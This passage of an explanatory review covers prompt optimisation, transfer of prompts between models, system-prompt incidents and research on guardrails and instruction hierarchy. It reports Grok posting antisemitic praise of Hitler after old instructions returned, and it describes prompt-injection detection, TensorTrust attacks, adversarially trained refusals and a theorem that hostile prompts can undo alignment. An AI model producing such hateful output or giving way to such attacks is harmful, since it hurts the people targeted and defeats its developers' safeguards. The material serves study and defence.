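TextGrad's prompts improved tracking but worsened deduction, and on average they did no better than the plain prompt. TextReg scored highest in every row, but much of its 7-point average lead over TextGrad comes from extra computation. TextReg makes 174 calls to GPT-4o per search, while TextGrad makes 84. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad make 180 calls and choose among several rewrites at each step, the lead shrank to 2.3 points. Their headline gain of 11.8 points over TextGrad also overstates TextReg's benefit. It comes from Phi-3.5 Mini on five-object deduction, where TextReg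 scored 57.9% and the plain prompt scored 57.0%.

The evidence that longer prompts reduce accuracy is weak. Over twelve steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, while accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8% on two of the models. But most of the growth came in the first three steps, when accuracy rose slightly. REVOLVE, another optimiser in the comparison, ended with shorter prompts than TextReg but lower accuracy.

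The experiment changed the model as well as the data, and this seems to matter a good deal. When Llama 3 8B answered both the training and the test questions, TextGrad scored 47.6% on seven-object tracking, up from 38.0% when Qwen had answered the training questions. TextReg's lead fell from 10.3 points to 3.2. On Phi-3.5 Mini, the same change moved the comparison slightly in TextReg's favour. So at least on Llama, much of the apparent overfitting to easy puzzles came from optimising a prompt on one model and using it on another.

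TextReg generalised better to harder puzzles, but with Qwen it scored about two points below TextGrad on new three-object puzzles. Its advantage on the harder puzzles was smaller with a stronger model, at 1.0 to 2.2 points on Qwen2.5 32B.

### Answers gained and lost

An optimised prompt can lose part of its advantage even when the new questions come from the same benchmark. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tracked individual answers before and after optimisation. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for up to three rounds, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini answered the questions. The optimiser returned an edited prompt in 17 of the 19 runs. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions available to the optimiser, but 5.2 points on the held-out test questions.

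| Benchmark | Model | Validation change | Test change | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA (hiding private details) | GPT-4o mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench (following format rules) | GPT-4o mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Hearsay (US evidence law) | GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
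| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 |

In total, the prompts corrected 101 wrong answers and made 59 right answers wrong, about three losses for every five gains. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, splits as lopsided as 10 to 0 and 12 to 2 would be rare, but the other seven splits would not be surprising.

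The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini shows that an optimised prompt can look reasonable and still barely improve test accuracy. The original prompt was one sentence asking whether a statement is hearsay. GPT-5 turned it into a six-step legal procedure, which raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test items, the model got 35 right with the original prompt and 36 with the optimised one, gaining seven correct answers and losing six.

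Part of the difference between validation and test scores is luck. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 questions, so one answer could move the score by several points. In about half the runs, the program also kept whichever round scored best on validation. The rest of the difference comes from fitting the questions the optimiser had seen. In a separate trial on hearsay, an earlier version of the optimiser raised test accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% without access to the test questions, and to 95.3% with access.

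Random variation between runs probably explains little of the turnover. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged IFBench prompt twice on GPT-4o mini, one of 42 answers changed, whereas editing the prompt changed ten. They also showed the optimiser which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. In five runs on hearsay, this cut changed answers per round from 5.2 to 3.1 on the questions used for feedback, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without this information.

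### Moving a prompt to another model

Ye and colleagues tested several optimised prompts for grade-school mathematics on models the prompts had not been tuned for. The prompts generally beat "Let's think step by step" on Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, but that phrase beat them all on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The researchers suspect that the phrase is common in the data used to train chat models. They also capped the length of their own prompts and note that longer ones might transfer better.

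Tests on newer models give similarly mixed results. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They usually still beat the starting prompts, though by less than on DeepSeek, and a few did worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved system prompts between models and found that accuracy on a hard set of inference problems fell by 1.4% on average. Each model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the problems.

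The most recent test, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), uses chess puzzles. Moving an optimised prompt to another model raised accuracy in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. Qwen3.8 27B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all did significantly better with some prompts tuned on other models. One prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

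A prompt can fail completely on a new model when it contains only what the original model needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut down the worked examples in prompts for six models, keeping just enough for each model to follow the task's constraints. Most of the shortened prompts worked on other models too, but one made for Qwen2.5 32B worked on none of the other five. TextReg's preference for short prompts may therefore be safer when shortening removes special cases than when it removes everything the current model doesn't need.

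The differences can be large enough to matter for security. *AEGIS* (2025) optimised a prompt for detecting prompt injections, using GPT-4.1 mini.

| Share of injections detected | Before optimisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (used in the search) | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 15% |

The prompt carried over in the sense that every model improved. But a firm that kept the prompt when switching from GPT-4.1 mini to the cheaper nano version would go from missing about one injection in six to missing about six in seven. The figures also don't show how many harmless messages each model would flag, and Gemini's 98% would mean much less if Gemini flagged most of those too.

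The best prompts also differ between models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the agreement between models' rankings of prompts was 0.238, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who switches to another supplier's model can start from the old prompt, but needs to test it again and compare it with a plain one.

### Prompts that nobody can read

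Some optimised prompts are strings of words with no apparent meaning, and these can also work on models other than the one they were optimised for. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose a prompt's tokens one at a time, rewarding it for success on the task. One of its prompts for changing the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Five-token prompts averaged 75.8% on seven text-classification tasks with the model RoBERTa-large, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts. The prompts worked much less well when the researchers forced the search to produce fluent text.

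Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect on a model as a given readable prompt. They had the open model Vicuna 7B generate 100 replies to the readable prompt, then used gradient search to find the tokens that made those replies most likely.

They compared prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each reply to the original prompt has one probability under that prompt and another under the substitute. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, and it is zero only if both prompts give exactly the same distribution of replies. For "Describe the star formation process", the garbled twin ended in "cation of stars efect" and had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the replies, wrote "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which reads far better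 but had a divergence of 16.3. In natural logarithms, 4.4 means that a typical reply is about 80 times less likely under the twin than under the original, which is a small difference when spread over all the words of the reply. The twin had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess for 92 of 100 prompts.

Melamed and colleagues then gave the 100 twins to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top mark on 75 of them, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Vicuna itself got it on only 71, so many of the other models' failures may come from searches that never found a good twin. Readable fragments may partly explain the successes. For example, the twin of a prompt about aerating soil still contains "aerate soil", from which a capable model could guess the request.

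Deng and colleagues report that prompts move better from small models to large ones, while Melamed and colleagues found the opposite in the Pythia family of models. The findings mostly agree when Deng and colleagues' prompts are compared with prompts tuned on the receiving model. By that measure, their prompts lost an average of 6.8 points when moved to a larger model of the same family and 4.6 when moved to a smaller one. Large models score higher with almost any prompt, so accuracy tends to rise when a prompt moves to a larger model, even if the prompt fits that model less well.

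Melamed and colleagues tested whether the odd tokens in garbled prompts matter as well as the readable fragments. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token. The replies generally changed more for garbled prompts than for natural ones, so the odd tokens do matter, at least on the model used in the search. Shuffling the tokens gave less consistent results: garbled prompts tolerated it better than natural ones on Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, about equally well on Vicuna, and worse on Mistral. A developer would have to copy a garbled prompt exactly, because a program that stripped out unusual characters could change what the prompt does, and nobody could spot the damage by reading it.

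## Small edits and many rules in the system prompts of real products

Faults in a readable prompt can also be easy to miss. Developers add lines to a system prompt as problems come up, and a new line can affect behaviour that it doesn't mention. In 2025 and 2026, two companies, by their own accounts, traced failures in live products to a few such lines.

### Three old lines in Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it in posts on X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, embraced the name "MechaHitler" and repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI said an update to the surrounding software had fed the bot a set of deprecated instructions (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

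| Pacific time, July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 July | xAI adds a "politically incorrect" line to Grok's public system prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The update brings back the old instructions |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the posts and starts to investigate |
| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | After 16 hours, xAI pauses Grok's replies |
| 8 July, later | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
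| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and names the lines it blames |

xAI found those lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking how the output changes. Willison (2025) reproduces all three. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in its reply. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

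None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to give an engaging reply. The instruction about tone also made Grok follow earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. Musk had already said on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which fits its tendency to follow those posts.

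A separate, public edit told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 9 July, before xAI had named the other three instructions, Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from this edit. The timing fits the three old instructions better, since the public one had been live for at least a day before they returned. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes complaints about partisan replies, such as one calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental". But xAI gave no figures from its ablations and didn't say whether the three old instructions would have done the same harm without the public one.

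Outside evidence suggests that the public edits themselves affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the New York Times asked Grok the same questions while xAI was changing its prompt. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt changed answers on some topics much more easily than on others.

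xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. That is true of the faulty update, but a prompt works only through a model, and a different model might have followed the same three lines without praising Hitler.

An earlier prompt change had a simpler side effect. In May 2025, someone at xAI made what the company called an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes.

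### Length limits in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which reads files, runs commands and edits code by calling software tools. The model Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. The company released the change with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026.

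After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. Anthropic says the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but it doesn't name those changes.

A drop of this size is hard to detect. Suppose a test has 500 programming tasks, and the model solves 80% of them before an edit and 77% after it. With one independent run of each version, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop or show a false one. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluation or say how many other evaluations showed no drop. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

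InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) treats one user's experience as confirmation. The user said the prompt still contained brevity instructions after 20 April and wrote a script to counteract them, which improved the output. But the script targeted five suspected faults at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the length limits.

Anthropic wrote the limits to correct a tendency in Opus 4.7, but they also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and has told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model.

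### Side effects and interactions

Both edits changed the prompt's meaning, so neither incident is prompt brittleness in the sense that Brittlebench measures. A model should write differently when its prompt tells it to be brief or to match the tone of a thread. But the edits also had unintended effects, such as changing the quality of the code. A developer who tested only paraphrases of the old prompt would have missed both problems.

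Lines can also interact, so removing them one at a time can mislead. The invented figures below give the share of tasks a model solves with two lines, A and B, in two cases.

| Lines in the prompt | Harmful only together | Each harmful alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| A | 80% | 77% |
| B | 80% | 77% |
| A and B | 77% | 77% |

In the first case, removing A restores the score, and a developer who stops there will blame A alone. In the second, removing either line changes nothing, so both look harmless. Testing every combination of lines would show which ones lower the score, but a 20-line prompt has over a million combinations.

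Real prompts contain many instructions that could interact in this way. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) analysed the system prompts of three coding assistants, which ranged from 245 to 1,490 lines. In the longest, a version of Claude Code's prompt from February 2026, he found 21 places where instructions might interfere with each other. Four were direct contradictions. For example, one part told the model to use its to-do list "VERY frequently", while the instructions for saving finished code said never to use it. Another 13 were rules that the prompt repeated in slightly different words.

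Mason studied the text and didn't test how the model behaved. A sensible reader would probably take the ban on the to-do list as an exception to the general rule, and a capable model may do the same. But someone who edits one copy of a repeated rule could easily leave the others unchanged. Mason estimates that a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model.

Controlled tests show that system prompts can have large side effects. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle images as well as text, with and without added system messages. Adding a system message lowered accuracy on the underlying task by 30 to 70%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 52.4. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, if a required format made correct answers harder to recognise.

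The same line can also affect one model and not another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested several system prompts and found that one persona made Qwen3 8B follow instructions much less reliably but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to follow instructions better did not help.

### How many rules a model can follow at once

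A prompt can fail because it contains too many rules, even when none of them conflict. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), a Berkeley group separate from the Mu and colleagues who developed RoP, tested this with the system prompt of a text adventure based on the game *Monkey Island*. They added 1 to 20 rules, each requiring the model to output certain text under a certain condition, and triggered them one by one in random order. They ran 100 conversations per model at each number of rules, and a conversation passed only if the model obeyed every rule.

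GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 coped fairly well with a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20, even though no user message tried to trick them or conflicted with a rule. The researchers also counted the guardrails in real prompts from two collections of user-made assistants, OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingFace's HuggingChat, and found an average of 5.1, though some prompts had far more.

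The all-or-nothing scoring accounts for much of the fall. If a model obeys each rule with probability r, independently of the others, it obeys all G rules with probability r^G. With r = 0.86, that is 47% for five rules and 5% for twenty. A model that obeys most of its rules can therefore have a pass rate near zero. Even one broken rule may still matter to the shop, though, if it is the one about refunds.

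Newer models can follow more rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules set the length, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each number of rules, and a program checked every essay. The table gives the percentage of essays that obeyed every rule.

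| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

This fall is too steep for the formula to explain. Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules implies that it obeyed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have passed 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. Either extra rules distract the model from the others, or the essay gets harder to write as it has to include more required words, but Eliav's test doesn't show which.

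Putting the rules in the system prompt did not reliably make models obey them. With 160 rules, Haiku 4.5 obeyed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, while Gemini obeyed 8.7 points fewer. Position made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Layout mattered little for most models, but with 40 or more rules, Gemini did much worse when they were in prose or a table than when they were in plain lines. Its visible reply often contained no essay, only what looked like the end of its private check of the rules.

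### The RealGuardrails tests

The adventure game tests whether a model can follow many simple rules at once. The Berkeley group also built RealGuardrails, which tests whether a model keeps following a realistic system prompt when the conversation leads away from it. It uses 14 system prompts based on real ones from the same two collections, with an added rule to stay on task.

Mu and colleagues wrote 239 of the test messages by hand. Some fit the system prompt and others conflict with it, but none use special tricks. In one test, the system prompt describes an assistant that only writes sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about cancelling a subscription. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, but GPT-4o declined. About half of the handwritten tests add a list of banned words to the prompt, which made them harder.

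Another 504 tests use 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, to distract the model. The examples did more harm when spread over many turns of conversation than when all in one message. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134.

The table gives pass rates in percent. TensorTrust is a separate set of attacks from an online game in which players try to get past each other's prompts.

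| Model | Handwritten | Distractors | TensorTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 85.6 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Llama, trained on good answers | 50.6 | 29.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama, trained on good answers, then on pairs | 66.9 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama, no training, with guidance | 57.7 | 78.8 | 61.0 |

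The two kinds of training had very different effects. Training Llama to imitate about 151,000 example answers raised its score on TensorTrust by over 20 points but halved its score on the distractors. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 30,000 pairs of answers, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Many of the worse answers came from a small model that often ignored its system prompt. After both stages, Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o mini on all five of the main benchmarks. Mu and colleagues suggest that bad examples help because a guardrail has a clear right and wrong.

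Classifier-free guidance needs no training. At each step, the program calculates the next token's probability with the system prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

log p_new = log p_without + γ (log p_with − log p_without), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary model. Suppose a customer of the shop demands a refund, and the reply can start with "Sorry" or "Sure". If "Sorry" has a probability of 60% with the system prompt and 30% without it, setting γ to 1.5 raises it to 74%. The method also excludes tokens to which the model itself gives a low probability. It helped the ordinary Llama on every benchmark but added little after DPO, and it roughly doubles the computation. Asking the model to check and edit its own reply gave mixed results, as did marking each token with the role it came from. Giving the system prompt more weight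 in the model's attention brought little improvement.

The advantage of reasoning models varied by test. OpenAI's o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 18 points on the handwritten tests and 27 on the distractors, but the two were about level on TensorTrust. Mu and colleagues think reasoning helps a model more with finding the relevant rule in a long conversation than with handling conflicts between instructions. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. R1, the reasoning model, did 21 points better than V3 on the distractors and no better on the handwritten tests. DeepSeek's input format places the system prompt at the front of the conversation without marking it as special, and the researchers infer that DeepSeek hadn't made system prompts a priority.

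### How models learn to put the system prompt first

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for teaching models this precedence. They trained models to follow a lower-ranking instruction when it is compatible with those above it and to ignore it when it conflicts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes the method briefly.

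Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, put this rule in terms of sets. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the i-th role allows, going from the system down through the developer and the user to tools. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If a customer asks the shop's assistant to answer in Spanish, some replies satisfy both the shop and the customer, and the model should choose one of them. If the customer demands a refund without an order number, no reply satisfies both, and the model should ignore the demand. Taken literally, the formula would also discard the request for Spanish if both came in the same message. Guo and colleagues presumably mean to discard only the part that conflicts.

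Their training works as follows:

1. Take a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that can check whether a reply obeys it.
2. Have an attacking model write a lower-ranking message that conflicts with the instruction, try it on the model in training, and revise it within a fixed number of attempts.
3. Have the model in training answer the final message several times.
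4. Score the answers with the program and adjust the weights to make the successful ones more likely.

The instructions are easy to follow on their own, so a failure probably means the model followed the wrong message. Some tasks include harmless requests that look forbidden, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

This training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 88 to 95% on the RealGuardrails distractors and from 82 to 89% on the handwritten tests. Its score for obeying the system prompt over a conflicting user message rose from 84 to 95% on one of OpenAI's internal tests, but its score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66%.

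The most detailed comparison of models is *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security firm HiddenLayer. They tested 32 model configurations on user requests that the system prompt forbids. The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen3 235B 60.4%. When the request was compatible with the system prompt, the average was 96.6%, so most of the failures come from the conflict.

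How often models complied depended heavily on the type of rule. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. They stayed on permitted topics 97.1% of the time, but when the system prompt required details that the user wanted left out, they included them 68.7% of the time.

A developer who can't retrain the model can still word the rule more strictly. In a set of 99 direct conflicts, models obeyed a plain rule 78.3% of the time. Adding instructions to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports, in its overview of earlier work, that stating the ranking of messages in the prompt helps little. The two findings are compatible because a general ranking of messages doesn't specify which requests to refuse, while the added instructions concern one rule.

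Also prescribing the exact refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. The models may not have broken the original rule any more often, since a reply that obeyed it but left out the prescribed refusal also counted as a failure.

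## Aligning a model by prompt alone, and a theorem on its limits

In real products, system prompts go to models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A harder test of prompt-level alignment starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. When asked a question, a base model may repeat it, make up more questions or continue with related material. In 2023, researchers showed that a short prompt could make such a model behave much like a trained assistant. The same year, another group proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough hostile prompt can undo the effect of any such prompt.

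### Three examples in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It opens with a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. The questions cover types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In the last answer, the assistant sympathises, declines to help and suggests talking to someone.

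To explain why so little text might be enough, Lin and colleagues compared the base Llama 2 7B with its trained version. The trained model answered 1,000 questions, and at each token they checked what the base model would have written next, given the same preceding text. The base model's top choice matched the trained model's in 77.7% of positions, and the trained model's token was among the base model's top three in 92.2%. Most differences were in words of style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and they were largest near the start of an answer. The base model already has the knowledge, so a few examples of how an assistant opens and lays out its answers can achieve much of what training does.

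This comparison makes the two models look more alike on safety than they are. The trained model generated all the earlier words, and once an answer begins "I cannot", almost any model will continue with a refusal. Whether a reply starts with "Sorry" or "Sure" depends on a single token, so that difference hardly affects the 77.7%.

The table gives URIAL's scores on a scale of 1 to 5. In each cell, the first number is the average score for six qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, and the second is the score for safety alone. GPT-4 judged the responses to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT judged the responses to 200 harmful ones.

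| Model | Base, plain template | Base with URIAL | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Not given | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |

On the two stronger base models, both from 2023, URIAL beat the trained versions on average. But when *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, the trained versions did better in most cases. The safety scores come from fixed lists of harmful requests, so they measure only resistance to static attacks.

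### What one sentence did to the safety score

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, kept URIAL's three questions but replaced the answers with ones written by GPT-4. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored safety from 1 to 5.

| Model | URIAL's answers | GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's answers plus one refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
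| Llama 2 7B | 4.97 | 3.50 | 3.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.95 | 3.84 | 4.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.00 | 4.92 | 4.93 |

The 13B model lost 1.11 points on average, though 67 of its 100 replies still got the top score and 21 got the lowest. GPT-4's answer to the torture question was responsible, advising against revenge and suggesting a calm talk, but it did not explicitly refuse. URIAL's answer includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." Adding this sentence to GPT-4's answer recovered almost half of the loss on the 13B model and about a quarter on the 7B model.

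Lin and colleagues had called URIAL robust to the choice of examples because a different set of three scored 4.64 on Mistral 7B, compared with 4.63 for the original. Both findings can be right. A new set of examples may do no harm if it shows the same behaviour, but a small model that has never seen a plain refusal may answer a harmful request in the detailed, friendly style of the examples. A developer comparing the two versions would probably have called both safe.

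Leaving out parts of the prompt could also cause unexpected failures. When Huang and colleagues gave the 70B model the system prompt without the examples or the headings that separate questions from answers, in 161 of 200 cases it started a new "Query:" instead of replying. The smaller models handled the same prompt. URIAL was also worse than training at getting models to follow instructions that a program can check. The 70B model scored 31.1% with URIAL, and the trained version scored 45.5%. This is a serious weakness for anyone adding guardrails, since each guardrail is another instruction to follow.

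### Align-Pro and the distance to fine-tuning

URIAL is one fixed prompt written by hand. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, asked how close an optimised prompt can come to fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. In their method, a small model called the prompter rewrites each user message x as x′, and a larger model with frozen weights answers the rewritten message. A reward r, learned from human preferences, scores the answer y. Let ρ(x′|x) be the probability that the prompter writes x′, and ρ₀ the prompter before optimisation. The objective is

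max over ρ of E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( ρ ‖ ρ₀ ).

The KL term measures how far the prompter has moved from where it started, and λ sets the price of moving. If R(x, x′) is the average reward for answers to x′, the best prompter is

ρ*(x′|x) = ρ₀(x′|x) · exp( R(x, x′) / λ ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula keeps every rewrite the prompter might have produced and makes the better ones more likely, as in this invented example with λ = 0.2.

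| Rewrite | Starting probability | Average reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message left unchanged | 50% | 0.4 | 13% |
| Adds a request for detail | 30% | 0.6 | 22% |
| Adds detail and a caution | 20% | 0.9 | 65% |

The average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.77. A large λ would barely change the probabilities, while a tiny one would make the prompter almost always choose the last rewrite.

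Trivedi and colleagues then bound how far this falls short of the best fine-tuned model π*. Write π for the frozen model and TV for total variation distance, which is 0 when two models give identical answers and 1 when their answers never overlap. If rewards run from 0 to r_max, then

shortfall ≤ r_max · E[ TV(π*, π) ] + r_max · E[ TV(π on x, π on x′) ] − λ · E[ KL( ρ* ‖ ρ₀ ) ].

The first term is how much fine-tuning would change the frozen model, and no prompter can reduce it. The second is how much the answers change when the unoptimised prompter rewrites the message. The third offsets the other two to account for optimising the prompter.

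In the example, suppose the two distances are 0.5 and 0.2, and rewards cannot exceed 1. The KL term is 0.52, so the credit is 0.10 and the bound is 0.60. But fine-tuning that changes half of the answers can raise the reward from 0.4 to at most 0.9, so the real shortfall is no more than 0.13, and the bound is true but loose.

Trivedi and colleagues infer that limited prompt optimisation can match fine-tuning, because the credit can cancel the other terms. But a developer can't choose the size of the credit, which is large only if some rewrites earn much more reward than others. If no rewrite improves the frozen model's answers, ρ* equals ρ₀ and the credit is zero.

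In tests with two prompters, two frozen models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and three datasets, GPT-4 preferred Align-Pro's answers to those of the frozen model alone in 58% of comparisons on average, and preferred the frozen model's in 29%. Align-Pro won in eleven of the twelve combinations and tied in the other. Both frozen models had already had safety training, so the results don't show what the prompter could do with a model that hadn't. The theory concerns average reward rather than the worst case, and the researchers ran no attacks. They list prompt brittleness among the method's limitations.

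Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of attacks on a base model aligned by its prompt alone. The closest is a small comparison by Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They gave adversarial prompts to five trained models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in three conditions: with no added defence, with a safety system prompt, and with that prompt plus a keyword filter. Every model produced some harmful output in at least one condition. The researchers call the comparison qualitative and used keywords to classify outputs as harmful, so it does not reliably estimate how much the safety prompt helped.

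### The model as a mixture

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of two text distributions, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the badly behaved distribution has a small weight α. Each sentence of the prompt shifts weight toward the distribution more likely to have produced it, and the model continues the text using the updated weights.

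Let P(s) be the probability that the model assigns to a sequence of sentences s, and P₊ and P₋ the probabilities under the good and bad components. Then

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s).

A scoring function rates the behaviour in any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem for a model without an aligning prompt needs three assumptions:

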